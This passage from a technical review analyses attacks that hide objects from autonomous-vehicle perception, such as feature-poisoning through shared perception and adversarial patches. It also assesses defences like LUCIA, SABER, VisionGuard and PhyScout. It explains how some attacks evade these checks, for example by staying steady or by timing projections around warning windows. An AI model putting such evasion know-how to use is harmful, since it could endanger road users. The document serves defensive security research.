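Many of the attacks described so far would affect only one of the two cars. A laser aimed at the ego vehicle's LiDAR doesn't reach the oncoming car's, and a patch on the rear of the stopped car isn't visible from the front. But an object on the stopped car's roof is visible from every side, so both cars may miss it and the car beneath it if they run the same detector.

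Sharing also creates errors. If the oncoming car is 40 metres from the stopped car and misjudges its own heading by one degree, it will misplace the stopped car by 0.7 metres. More seriously, the ego vehicle can't verify what the other car sends, and an attacker might control that car. Research on shared perception mostly studies this danger. It usually assumes that the ego vehicle's own sensors are trustworthy and the messages are suspect, but in a laser attack on the ego vehicle, the reverse is true.

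### How SOMBRA removes objects through shared data

Cars can share raw scans, finished object lists or something in between. The most accurate systems share features, which are the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes for each patch of road. For each patch $x$, the receiving car combines its own features with those of the others:

$$\tilde X(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\,X_j(x), \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j(x) = 1$$

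The features from car $j$ are $X_j$, and their weight is $\alpha_j$. An attention mechanism sets the weights according to how relevant each car's features seem. Because the weights add up to 1, increasing one car's weight reduces the total weight of the others.

Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, exploit this with an attack called SOMBRA. The attacker controls one participating car and knows the fusion model. It slightly alters the features it sends, with two aims: to raise its own weight and to make the target's location look like empty road. If the alteration raises the attacker's raw relevance score by $\Delta$ and $N$ cars take part, the attacker's weight is at most

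$$\alpha_a \le \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + N - 1}$$

With five cars, that is 20% with no alteration and 83% with $\Delta = 3$. With fifty cars, it is 29% with $\Delta = 3$ and 89% with $\Delta = 6$. Adding honest cars therefore weakens the attack much more slowly than the attacker can strengthen it. In a simulated traffic jam with 50 cars, SOMBRA removed between 71% and 100% of objects, depending on the model, though one model missed 40% even without an attack.

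The table shows how often SOMBRA hid a randomly chosen vehicle from four fusion models. The target was visible either to the victim's own LiDAR or only to other cars. The last two columns show how often a victim using LUCIA, the defence from the same paper, still detected the target.

| Fusion model | Hidden, within view | Hidden, out of view | Detected with LUCIA, within view | Detected with LUCIA, out of view |
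|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.6% | 98.8% | 94.0% | 52.8% |
| CoAlign | 99.1% | 98.4% | 94.9% | 60.0% |
| Where2comm | 78.2% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 71.9% |
| V2VAM | 97.4% | 97.2% | 85.9% | 37.7% |

The first column is the most troubling because these targets were in plain view of the victim's own LiDAR, and the victim lost them by giving more weight to another car's data. It might well have detected them without any sharing. As with fusion between sensors, the system overrode correct evidence.

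### How LUCIA assigns trust

LUCIA compares the cars' features before merging them. It compresses each car's features, adds up their differences from everyone else's, and converts the totals $s_i$ into trust scores:

$$T_i = 1 - \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

It then multiplies each car's weight by its trust score. Suppose two honest cars differ from each other by 1 and from the attacker by 6. The cars' total differences are 7, 7 and 12, so the honest cars each get a trust score of 0.99 and the attacker gets 0.01.

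With only two cars, there is only one difference to add, so both have the same total and each gets 0.5, whichever one is sending false data. LUCIA needs at least one more honest car to tell them apart.

LUCIA adds about a millisecond per frame. When an attacker copied the victim's features to appear consistent, LUCIA still preserved the target in 87% to 90% of cases for three of the models and in 56% for V2VAM.

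LUCIA is much less successful when the target vehicle is out of the victim's view. Wang, Muller and colleagues report that it identified the attacker every time, so the problem is probably that too few other cars detect the target. Ignoring the attacker's data removes the false information, but the victim can only learn about the target if another honest car detects it.

### One omission among many correct reports

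Liu and colleagues retested LUCIA in October 2026. Two of them had also worked on LUCIA, which makes their unfavourable results more convincing. They compared it with two other defences, ROBOSAC and MATE, and with their own proposal, SABER. ROBOSAC accepts a group of cars if their combined results mostly match the ego vehicle's own. MATE keeps one trust score for each car, based on all its reports. The table gives the results for attacks that hide one object through shared features, measured after ten attacked frames. The "local attack" is an earlier one that changes only the features around its target.

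| Defence | Local attack: attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged | SOMBRA: attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 3.9% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| LUCIA | 30.0% | 27.7% | 90.9% | 3.3% |
| MATE | 94.7% | 26.0% | 97.1% | 26.7% |
| SABER | 85.9% | 1.3% | 85.9% | 1.6% |

LUCIA detects SOMBRA because it alters features across the whole map. Against the local attack, LUCIA does hardly better than chance, since a change around one object barely affects the total difference. LUCIA also flagged 27% of cars before any attack began, and its formula may be the reason. If three honest cars had totals of 7, 7 and 10, perhaps because the third was viewing a different stretch of road, the third would get a trust score of 0.09, below the test's threshold of 0.1.

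ROBOSAC fails for a similar reason. If a car reports nine objects correctly and omits the tenth, 90% of its list still matches, so ROBOSAC misses the omission. SABER avoids this by keeping a separate record for each pair of car and object. It first looks for a car that repeatedly fails to report the same nearby object. As in the cross-sensor check, it counts a missing report only if the car has declared that location visible.

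For a suspicious pair, SABER uses the other cars' reports to estimate the probability $q$ that the object exists. If the car omits the object, the consistency of its report is $1 - q$, and the weight of the evidence is proportional to $|2q - 1|$. When the other reports give a 90% probability that the stopped car is there, an omission has a consistency of only 0.1 and a weight of 0.8. When they are evenly divided, the weight is zero. The car's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score for any object under assessment, so nine correct reports no longer make up for one wrong one.

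SABER judges each car against an estimate that excludes that car's own reports. If an attacker's reports contributed to the estimate, it would no longer be an independent check on the attacker. In a test with shared object lists, including each car's own reports cut the detection rate from 90.3% to 5.5% at the same threshold. Part of that drop came from a change in the scale of the scores, but even with adjusted thresholds, the version that included these reports raised more false alarms.

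SABER's design leaves gaps. An attack lasting one or two frames may end before the check reacts, and an attacker who keeps switching targets spreads the evidence over several records. An attacker can also declare that the stopped car is out of view. Liu and colleagues exclude this case because it withholds information without supplying a false observation, but the result may be the same for an ego vehicle that depends on the report.

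More deliberate attacks on such defences already exist. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) presents one that reduced the success of existing defences by up to 62% and ran at about 30 frames per second, fast enough for use on the road. The attack appeared eight months before SABER, and Liu and colleagues did not include it in their tests.

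Even a perfect comparison needs enough uncompromised cars. Liu and colleagues concede that SABER may be unable to determine which report is right when one uncompromised car reports the stopped car and one compromised car reports an empty lane. On a quiet road, there may be no third car to compare against.

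## Checking perception against the car's own motion

On a quiet road there may be no third car to check against, but the ego vehicle can still measure its own movement. A GPS receiver gives its position, and an inertial sensor measures its acceleration and rotation. VisionGuard, Han and colleagues' defence, takes input only from these two sensors, so it needs no box, features or points from the hidden object. It looks for the effect of an unreliable object list on the driving, such as a car that brakes for a stop sign, speeds up and then brakes again.

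### How VisionGuard predicts the next movement

VisionGuard first combines the two sensors into one estimate of the car's position, heading and speed. In the simulations, the GPS receiver gave 12.5 readings a second, so a car at 15 metres per second moved 1.2 metres between readings, and every reading contained some error. A Kalman filter smooths this out. It calculates where the car should be now, $\hat S_t$, assuming constant acceleration since the last step, and then corrects the result with the new measurement $z_t$. In simplified notation,

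$$S_t = K z_t + (1 - K)\,\hat S_t$$

This is the same weighted correction that a tracker applies to other objects.

The second part forecasts the car's motion with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its recent values and forecasting errors. Han and colleagues trained the model on 100 simulated drives with ordinary accelerating, steering and braking. Every five frames, the model makes two forecasts. One predicts a single state from five states spread over the last 25 frames, and the other predicts the next five states from the last five. The differences between the forecasts and the filtered state are $r_1$ and $r_2$.

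The third part decides whether those differences amount to an attack:

1. In the normal state, nothing happens until $r_1$ exceeds 0.2 and $r_2$ exceeds 0.4 at the same time.
2. VisionGuard then enters a warning state for up to 50 steps and adds up $r_1 + r_2$ at each step.
3. If the total passes a threshold, set at 8 or 10 in most tests, it declares an attack. The car ignores further commands from the planner and slows to a stop.
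4. If the 50 steps run out first, the total returns to zero and the state to normal.

Forecasts that are too accurate can hide an attack. When Han and colleagues made a new forecast at every frame from the last five frames, the forecasts followed the attacked car's erratic motion so closely that attacked and normal drives looked alike.

### Why flickering detections show up in the driving

Normal driving also contains sudden changes, so VisionGuard waits before it declares an attack. Suppose a car starts braking for a stop sign that it detects in every frame. With invented but plausible numbers, $r_1 + r_2$ might be 0.8 for the first five steps and 0.05 for the other 45, once the forecasts have adjusted to steady braking. The total over the 50 steps is 6.25, below a threshold of 10.

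A printed pattern may hide the sign at some distances and angles but not others, so the car brakes when the sign appears and speeds up again when it disappears. If the sum alternates between five steps at 0.8 and five at 0.1, the total passes 10 at the 22nd step.

The car's motion changes only if the detector reports the sign at least some of the time, so VisionGuard doesn't find objects that the detector never reports. It does flag intermittent detections as suspicious, unlike a planner that only follows the latest object list.

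Tracking also affects how much the flicker disturbs braking. If the tracker keeps a lost object long enough to bridge the gaps in detection, the car brakes smoothly and VisionGuard has nothing to flag, though the car is also safer. VisionGuard is most useful when the gaps are long enough for the tracker to drop the object but the detector keeps finding it again.

### Results on hidden objects

Han and colleagues say they tested nine attacks, but their table of detection rates lists only six. One of the six appears twice, with different goals, so the table has seven entries, three of which are hiding attacks. VisionGuard detected all seven in ten simulated runs each, at ten frames per second.

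| Attack | Hidden object | Warning | Attack declared | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP | Stop sign | Frame 35 | Frame 65 | 100% |
| ShapeShifter, hiding version | Stop sign | Frame 25 | Frame 50 | 100% |
| Adv-MSF | Bench | Frame 35 | Frame 60 | 100% |

Cao, Wang and colleagues shaped the Adv-MSF object to fool camera and LiDAR together, so in this case motion data adds information that a second sensor may not.

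VisionGuard could still detect SLAP and ShapeShifter in rain, light fog and twilight, and on damaged roads. In an outdoor test, a small robotic vehicle drove at 5 metres per second towards stop signs 10 metres away. VisionGuard detected the SLAP pattern, which was printed instead of projected, in all 30 runs. With normal signs, it raised one false alarm in 30 runs when the sign was on the right and none when it was on the left. The vehicle had no GPS receiver, so it took its position from a detailed map.

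Heavy rain, dense fog and a very bumpy road also caused false alarms, because they made the detector unreliable. Stop-and-go traffic might cause them too, because a car following an erratic driver brakes and resumes repeatedly even if its perception is perfect. Han and colleagues don't report a separate result for stop-and-go traffic.

Han and colleagues' own threshold tests gave weaker results than the 100% detection rates. They varied the cumulative threshold over 20 attacked and 20 normal runs for each kind of attack. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, VisionGuard scored 0.89 for SLAP and 0.88 for ShapeShifter. These scores suggest that no single threshold caught every attack without a false alarm. Outsiders can't easily check the other attacks, because the code release includes recorded data only for SLAP. The simulator's developers had stopped maintaining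 it.

### Whether the alarm comes early enough

VisionGuard is slow because it can detect an attack only after the car has behaved oddly for a while. The computation itself takes about 3 milliseconds per frame. Han and colleagues report average detection times of 6.54 seconds for SLAP and 5.03 seconds for ShapeShifter. These times seem to be measured from the start of each run, since they match frames 65 and 50, so the gap between the warning and the declared attack is more informative. That gap was 2.5 to 3 seconds for the three hiding attacks.

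If a warning lasting 2.5 to 3 seconds begins when the stopped car is 60 metres ahead, and the ego vehicle averages 15 metres per second during the warning, it covers 37.5 to 45 metres. It then has 15 to 22.5 metres left and must brake at 5 to 7.5 m/s². The gradual stop that Han and colleagues give as an example of a safe response would be too late. In practice, the intermittent braking would already have slowed the ego vehicle somewhat, reducing the braking needed.

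The outdoor test left more room to stop, but the vehicle was travelling at only 5 metres per second (18 km/h). VisionGuard flagged an attack at frame 40, and the camera recorded 30 frames per second, so the vehicle had driven about 6.7 of its 10 metres if it held its speed. Stopping in the remaining 3.3 metres would require braking at 3.75 m/s².

The detector declares an attack as soon as the total passes the threshold, so a shorter warning period would only give the total less time to build up, without making the alarm faster. At 45 km/h, limiting the warning period to 80 steps missed one of 20 SLAP runs, 100 steps caught all of them, and 120 steps caused two false alarms in 20 normal runs. At 90 km/h, the best of the three limits tested was 50 steps, so the setting has to change with speed.

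### A removal that never flickers

If an attack hides the stopped car in every frame, the planner receives an empty road and keeps the speed at 15 metres per second. The forecast speeds are also 15 metres per second, and the GPS and inertial data match them, so both differences stay near zero. The drive is identical to one on a clear road until the collision, so the earlier argument about identical object lists also applies to motion data.

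Han and colleagues accept that if an attack is steady enough to stay below the warning threshold, VisionGuard "will not work as a consequence". They argue that nobody has a satisfactory way to build such an attack from a printed pattern or a shaped object.

A removal attack can avoid the alarm even if it starts after the detector has found the stopped car. Suppose the ego vehicle has begun braking when the attack permanently hides the stopped car. The ego vehicle then speeds up once and continues, much as it would if a car ahead had turned off the road. A single change of this kind may cause a warning but not an attack declaration.

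Evidence since 2024 has weakened the claim that steady attacks are infeasible. The strongest laser attacks on LiDAR hide a car almost continuously, and VisionGuard's published tests include no laser attack. Patches are also improving. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car carrying a camera drove at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a printed patch. The detector missed the person continuously from 4 metres away until contact, a period of more than two seconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover those 4 metres in about a quarter of a second, so this result is weak evidence about faster traffic.

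Attackers have also started to optimise for steadiness across frames. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) designs patterned clothing on simulated pedestrians who walk through reconstructed driving scenes, and penalises differences in the detector's confidence between neighbouring frames. The penalty matters because confidence scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 have the same average as three scores of 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.5 the person reappears only in the first case. The physical tests included walking pedestrians, which also violates VisionGuard's assumption that the attack object stands still.

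*AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks roadside pedestrian detectors, reports a similar advantage against a detector that combines successive frames. The detector filtered out attacks that varied from frame to frame, but a consistent attack prevented it from starting to track the person.

An attacker can exploit changes in viewing angle, which Han and colleagues consider the main cause of flicker. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) presents a fixed pattern on a vehicle, designed to look different from each angle so that the vehicle's bounding box drifts smoothly instead of jumping. This attack shifts the vehicle's perceived position rather than hiding it, but it shows that a static pattern can produce errors that are coherent over time. Xie and colleagues also designed their drone attack to stay consistent over time so that it would evade such checks.

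### Trust in GPS and inertial sensors

VisionGuard also assumes that no one has falsified the readings from its two motion sensors. Han and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can falsify GPS signals but point to existing protections, such as authentication. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists several more, including one that detects outliers among the positions of many devices and others that check inertial sensors against different sensors. These would have to run alongside VisionGuard, which has no such check of its own.

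An attacker who can consistently hide the stopped car does not need to falsify GPS. False motion data seems more useful for causing false alarms, because the autonomous car stops when its check reports an attack.

Attacks that use projectors are another gap. Han and colleagues exclude attackers who change a projection while the car approaches. They concede that an attacker who knows how long the warning period lasts could wait until it ends, by which time the total would have returned to zero, and then project again.

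### Checking whether the object's features are still there

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the car's motion to predict what the camera should record next. The system takes camera images, the car's estimated position and heading, and the object detector's boxes. It therefore needs much more input than VisionGuard does, including evidence of the object itself.

PhyScout finds small, distinctive details in each image, such as corners, by comparing each pixel's brightness with that of a ring of 16 pixels around it. By matching the same detail in successive images, it works out its position in three dimensions. If a box disappears, PhyScout does the following:

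1. It takes the details that were inside the box a moment ago.
2. It uses the relative speed of the object and the car to predict where the box and those details should be now.
3. It looks for matching details in the new image and calculates the average error $e$ between predicted and actual positions.
4. If the box is missing but $e$ is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, because the object still seems to be there.

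For the stopped car, the details might be the corners of the number plate and the edges of the rear window. If a lorry drives in front of them, they no longer match, so the error should be large and PhyScout should not raise an alarm. This gives it a way to tell occlusion from removal, which a check that only counts missed frames lacks. A patch fixed to the car shouldn't disturb the matching much, since it moves with the rest of the surface.

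In the simulated test, Xu and colleagues altered the detector's output directly instead of using a patch. The vehicle ahead vanished from its real position, and the error stayed far below the threshold of 10. PhyScout took 58 milliseconds, and a car at 15 metres per second travels less than a metre in that time. Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn a false perception result into a control command, so the alarm could come before the car acted on the false result.

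In an indoor test, a robotic vehicle approached stop signs from 5 metres away at 1 metre per second. PhyScout detected every hidden sign in 76 to 81 milliseconds and raised no false alarms. The scene was very slow and simple, and the team had chosen the thresholds from earlier runs of the same kinds of attack.

Xu and colleagues also tried to defeat PhyScout by moving the details in a recorded image, and had to shift more than 62% of them to disrupt its estimate of the car's own position. But that figure is for a whole image. The box around a distant car contains far fewer details, so an attacker with a changing display might need to disturb only a handful.

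In 2025, three of the same researchers, Xu, Deng and Zhang, extended the method to other robots in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*. Their version builds on visual odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from the way details shift between images. Its check for hidden obstacles follows almost the same steps as the earlier one and needs the same inputs. They report a 99.5% success rate across four kinds of attack, but give no separate rate for hiding attacks. The reported delay for hidden obstacles is 64 milliseconds. In fog, the success rate fell to zero, as it did for DetectorGuard and PercepGuard in the same comparison, because the detector's boxes flickered and the matching failed.

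| Method | Input | What must happen before an alarm | Time to alarm for hidden objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | GPS and inertial data | The car's motion becomes irregular | 2.5–3 s after the warning in simulation |
| PhyScout | Images, estimated position, boxes | The detector finds the object, then loses it | 58 ms in simulation |
| Visual odometry method | Images, estimated position, boxes | The detector finds the object, then loses it | 64 ms in simulation |

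PhyScout and its successor are much faster than VisionGuard and can detect an object that vanishes once and stays hidden. But if the attack hides the object from the moment it comes into view, they have no earlier bounding box to carry forward, so they miss that case too.

These checks may also raise many alarms in normal traffic. When a detector misses a visible car for a single frame, the box disappears but the details remain, which triggers an alarm. This probably didn't matter in the indoor test because the stop signs were so easy to detect. Such an alarm would be false as a sign of an attack, but it would correctly show that a car is missing from the object list. A system could tolerate a fair number of these alarms if it responded by restoring the car to the list instead of stopping.

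## What the gap means for testing and designing perception systems

A defence can catch 99% of misclassifications and still miss every removal, and an overall detection rate can hide this. In a test with 500 misclassifications and 500 removals, such a defence would have an overall detection rate of 49.5%. With 900 misclassifications and 100 removals, the rate would be 89.1%.

The score therefore depends on the mix of attacks that the researchers chose. If $w_g$ is the share of attacks with goal $g$, and $r_g$ is the detection rate for that goal, then

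$$r_{\text{test}} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g, \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = \min_g r_g$$

The second rate, which is zero in the example, applies to an attacker who knows the defence and picks the goal it handles worst. This rate is somewhat pessimistic, since not every attacker has the equipment for every kind of attack, but it is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

### What a test should report

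Reporting separate rates for misclassification, creation and removal would solve most of this problem. In the ATLAS benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the single-scan detector CenterPoint missed 77% of targets in the widest removal attack and reported 32% of phantoms in the hardest creation test. For MSF-8f, which combines eight scans, both rates were 54%. The two detectors' averages are almost identical, at 54.5% and 54%, even though CenterPoint is much more vulnerable to removal and MSF-8f to creation.

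Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps a running estimate of which parts of the scene should be occupied and compares each new scan with it before detection begins. In the widest removal attack, the defence cut one detector's miss rate from 87% to 82%. In one of the creation tests, however, the share of phantoms that the detector reported rose from 24% to 30%. These effects would partly cancel out in a score that combined the two kinds of test.

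Tests of removal attacks also need to separate objects the system had detected before the attack began from those it had not, because many checks that use tracks or earlier images work only for objects already detected. The miss rate also depends on how long the attack lasts. When ATLAS simulated a 40-degree removal attack on a version of CenterPoint that uses four scans, the miss rate was about 47% on the first attacked scan and about 90% once all four scans were affected. It fell to about 15% on the first clean scan afterwards. A test that altered only one scan would therefore have found about half the miss rate that the same attack reaches 0.3 seconds later.

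The effect of a defence can depend on distance. Chen and colleagues tested a defence for OpenPilot that makes random changes to each image, such as resizing it, to disrupt an attacker's pattern. Under their strongest attack, it reduced the average error in the estimated distance to the car in front from 34 metres to 5 when that car was within 20 metres. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, it increased the error from about 8 metres to more than 20.

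Anyone reporting a detection rate should also list the inputs that the attacker could not change. PercepGuard, for example, caught a much smaller share of attacks when attackers could falsify its other sensors as well as the camera, and VisionGuard's results are based on the assumption that GPS and inertial data are unaltered.

### When a missed detection becomes a crash

Even a separate score for object removal does not measure how often the car would crash. In the 2023 stop-sign simulations by Wang and colleagues, published attacks never made the car run the sign, but redesigned ones often did.

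The average success rate explains little of the difference in violations. One published attack hid the sign 71% of the time on average and caused no violations at 25 mph. A redesigned attack on another detector hid it 70% of the time on average and caused violations in 40% of runs at the same speed. Their success rates differed on the stretch of road before the car must start braking, which the redesign targeted. There, the published attack hid the sign 33% of the time and the redesigned one 66%.

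The earlier stop-sign attacks had no effect on the driving, but Wang and colleagues were wrong to conclude the same of earlier attacks in general. They also tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides the wearer. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian in ten runs per setting, before any redesign.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
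| 30 mph | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The average is 47%, and the redesigned shirt raised it to 82%. The original shirt probably did better than the original sign attacks because it worked at closer range. Against YOLOv5 at 15 to 20 metres, the shirt hid the pedestrian in about 37% of frames, while the sign attack succeeded in 0.3%.

These collision rates are rough because the simulation dropped detections at random. Real misses tend to cluster, which can help either the attacker or the tracker.

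Later tests on production cars support the finding that attacks that fool a detector often fail against the whole system. In the 2024 study of traffic-sign recognition, Wang and colleagues used attacks that had succeeded 52% of the time on average against unfamiliar detectors in the original papers. Their average success rate against the four commercial cars was under 7%. Wang and colleagues also recalculated earlier results to account for cars that remember a sign once they have detected it. After this correction, one design change that had seemed to raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by only about one.

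Research on other attacks is less reassuring. Lasers can hide a car continuously for several seconds, and the vehicle in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* hit a real obstacle. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested false data sent by another car in a simulator where the victim reacted to everything it received. The attack left a stopped vehicle on the object list but shifted it out of the victim's lane, which has much the same effect on a planner as removing it. The victim braked late in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, it was still moving at 22 km/h when it was 0.1 seconds, or about 60 centimetres, from impact.

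### Braking for an unknown object

Even a correct alarm may not identify what is missing or where it is. An empty sector in a LiDAR scan gives the missing object's direction, and an unexplained group of points gives its position, but an alarm from VisionGuard gives neither. The vehicle could safely stop at every alarm only if false alarms were very rare.

Published false alarm rates are hard to compare because they use different units. A rate of 1% means 1,080 false alarms an hour for a check that runs on 30 frames a second, 360 for one that runs on ten LiDAR scans a second, and 3.6 for one that produces one result for every ten seconds of driving. A rate per hour of driving would be much more useful.

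False braking can cause more crashes than a LiDAR check prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the check wrongly flags 0.1% of scans, which at 10 scans a second is 36 false alarms an hour, and that a real removal occurs once in 10,000 hours. The car makes an emergency stop at every alarm, and one stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision. Over 10,000 hours, the car makes 360,000 needless stops and is hit from behind 36 times, to prevent at most one crash. If the two kinds of crash are equally bad, the check does more harm than good unless its false alarm rate is below one an hour.

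Rear-end collisions are a realistic concern. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes simulated drives in which a tilted mirror produced a phantom object in the LiDAR data. The car running Autoware stopped for the phantom, and with the mirror at 45 degrees, the vehicle behind hit the stopped car in every attack episode.

The defence in that paper prevented the collisions, but it delays suspicious LiDAR returns, which would be risky if they came from a real obstacle. Those returns reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the others. At 15 metres per second, an ego vehicle would travel an extra 9 metres before its software received the delayed returns from a stopped car.

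A milder first response would make false alarms less harmful. Suppose an alarm sounds when the stopped car is 30 metres ahead and the software needs one second to recheck the data. If the ego vehicle holds its speed of 15 metres per second, it will have 15 metres left and must brake at 7.5 m/s². If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² during that second, it will have 16 metres left and be travelling at 13 metres per second, so braking at 5.3 m/s² is enough. When the alarm is false, the gentle braking reduces the vehicle's speed by only 2 metres per second. Thirty-six such slowdowns an hour would still annoy passengers, but they would be much less dangerous than 36 emergency stops.

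### A geometric check that can apply the brakes

A separate obstacle detector can make the decision easier, because it reports where the missing object is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety system that is built around an existing detector that uses simple geometry and can override the main driving software. The paper addresses ordinary failures and cites official investigations of four fatal crashes. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

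The detector, called Depth Clustering, compares neighbouring LiDAR points from the ground up. For two points that differ by $\Delta z$ in height and $\Delta x$ in horizontal distance, it calculates the slope

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$$

A sharp change in slope marks the start of an obstacle. If one pulse hits the road 19 metres away and the next hits the stopped car's bumper 20 metres away and 30 centimetres up, the slope between the two points is about 17 degrees, compared with zero on a flat road. That exceeds the 10-degree threshold, so the second point belongs to an obstacle.

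The full system then works as follows:

1. Depth Clustering lists the obstacles around the ego vehicle, without classifying them.
2. For each obstacle, the software checks whether the learned detector has reported something that covers it.
3. If not, it calculates whether the obstacle and the ego vehicle could collide within the time the ego vehicle needs to stop.
4. If they could, it applies the brakes. It releases them if the learned detector finds the obstacle.

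The check needs no labels because a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. This simplicity allowed Bansal and colleagues to prove how tall an object must be for the geometric step to find it at a given distance. From that they derived a safe speed. If the system can detect an obstacle in time to leave a stopping distance $D$, the car can brake at $a$, and the software takes $L$ seconds to respond, the limit is

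$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

The limit was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) for the simulated LiDAR and an object 0.75 metres tall, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The ego vehicle in the running example, at 15 metres per second, would be within the limit.

The calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes a response time of 0.01 seconds. The slowest runs of the two safety modules add up to 0.048 seconds, and a LiDAR that scans ten times a second can add another 0.1. A total of about 0.15 seconds would lower the limit to about 16.7 metres per second. Haze would have a larger effect, lowering the limit to about 12 metres per second, because by the paper's rule of thumb it cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth.

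Bansal and colleagues tested the geometric detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo, which contained 7,565 instances of an obstacle that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them, or 97.8%, which is high for a method that involves no learning. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes, which left no real misses. But they were judging their own system, and many of the instances show the same object in successive scans, so zero misses is less conclusive than it sounds.

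The next test was 2,400 simulated drives towards a stationary vehicle, some with the vehicle deleted from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the system avoided a collision whenever a car braking from the very start would have avoided one. Above the limit, it crashed more often than a car braking from the start.

Most defences against removal lack this kind of evidence, which covers the whole sequence from the missed object to the car stopping. It applies only to attacks that leave the target car's LiDAR points intact, such as a patch or an object on the roof. Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude false laser signals. If an attack deletes the target car's points, the geometric detector cannot find it, and the proof no longer holds.

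Several other limits would matter on the road:

- The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away. A car that pulls out from a side street may leave too little room to stop.
- Braking is the only response, even if steering around the obstacle would be safer.
- Because the comparison ignores labels, an attack could relabel the stopped car as something harmless to drive over, and the check would count it as detected.
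- The paper gives no rate of false braking. In one drive past a vehicle in the next lane, the check caused some extra braking with little effect on speed, but a single drive can't establish a rate per hour.

### Driving systems without an object list

Some newer systems, called end-to-end systems, go from sensor data to a driving path without producing an object list. In the ones that *AD²* examines, the parts exchange latent features, which are internal numbers without labels such as "car". PercepGuard could not run on such a system because there would be no class or track to compare.

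OpenPilot's network plans the driving directly from camera images, but it also reports the distance to the car in front, so a check could still use that output.

A network that plans a path without producing a list of objects has the same problem. If a hidden car leads the network to plan the same path as it would for an empty road, a check that uses only the path can't tell the two situations apart. A check with separate evidence could compare the path with the obstacles. Depth Clustering, for example, could detect that the planned path runs through something solid and that the self-driving car is running out of room to stop. This would work whether the network had missed the obstacle or had registered it and planned badly.

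Some manufacturers already run a second system in parallel. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software as an end-to-end stack paired with a safety-certified perception and planning stack, and says the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses it. The pairing should help against attacks that exploit a weakness in one network, but it would help much less against an attack on a sensor that both stacks depend on.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is consistent with the case for independent evidence.

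Large models may also be harder to fool. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, to detect and locate cars in simulated scenes. They then covered the cars in camouflage designed to deceive vehicle detectors. A conventional detector's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points, to 62%. Across this task and two others, the vision-language models' accuracy fell by less than 8% on average.

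They suggest running such a model alongside the existing perception software. But the camouflage targeted ordinary detectors, so the results don't show how well the models would perform against a pattern designed to fool them. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports successful attacks designed against driving models that combine vision, language and action, although NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 was relatively robust.

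Researchers can't count missed detections without an object list, so they have to measure what the car does. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) records collisions and departures from the road separately from cases where the car gets stuck. This separation is essential because a car that freezes and a car that hits a pedestrian both fail to complete the route.

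Driving outcomes can also be a misleading measure of an attack's effect. *ReasonBreak* found that one of its models often left the road even without an attack, which made the effect of the attack hard to isolate. An attack can also push an already unstable car away from one accident and into another. A fair test therefore needs a model that drives competently when it isn't attacked, and many paired drives from the same starting point, with and without the attack.

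### What the standards require

Safety standards treat an accidental miss and a deliberate removal separately, although both may lead to the same crash. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a detector misses a car in low sunlight. It requires developers to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk, and test for hazardous scenarios they haven't yet identified. It doesn't cover cybersecurity threats.

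ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from 2024, applies similar thinking to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety risks from inadequate outputs, such as an object list that omits a car.

UN Regulation 155 covers attacks and is legally binding where countries apply it, including in the European Union. A manufacturer must assess the cybersecurity risks of each vehicle type, take measures to detect and prevent attacks, and test those measures before the vehicle type gets approval. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulating the data a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor, which is very different from a laser that hides a car.

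None of the three sets a minimum detection rate for removal attacks or calls for a separate score. Whether anyone tests a car against these attacks therefore depends largely on the manufacturer's risk assessment and how closely the approval authority examines it.
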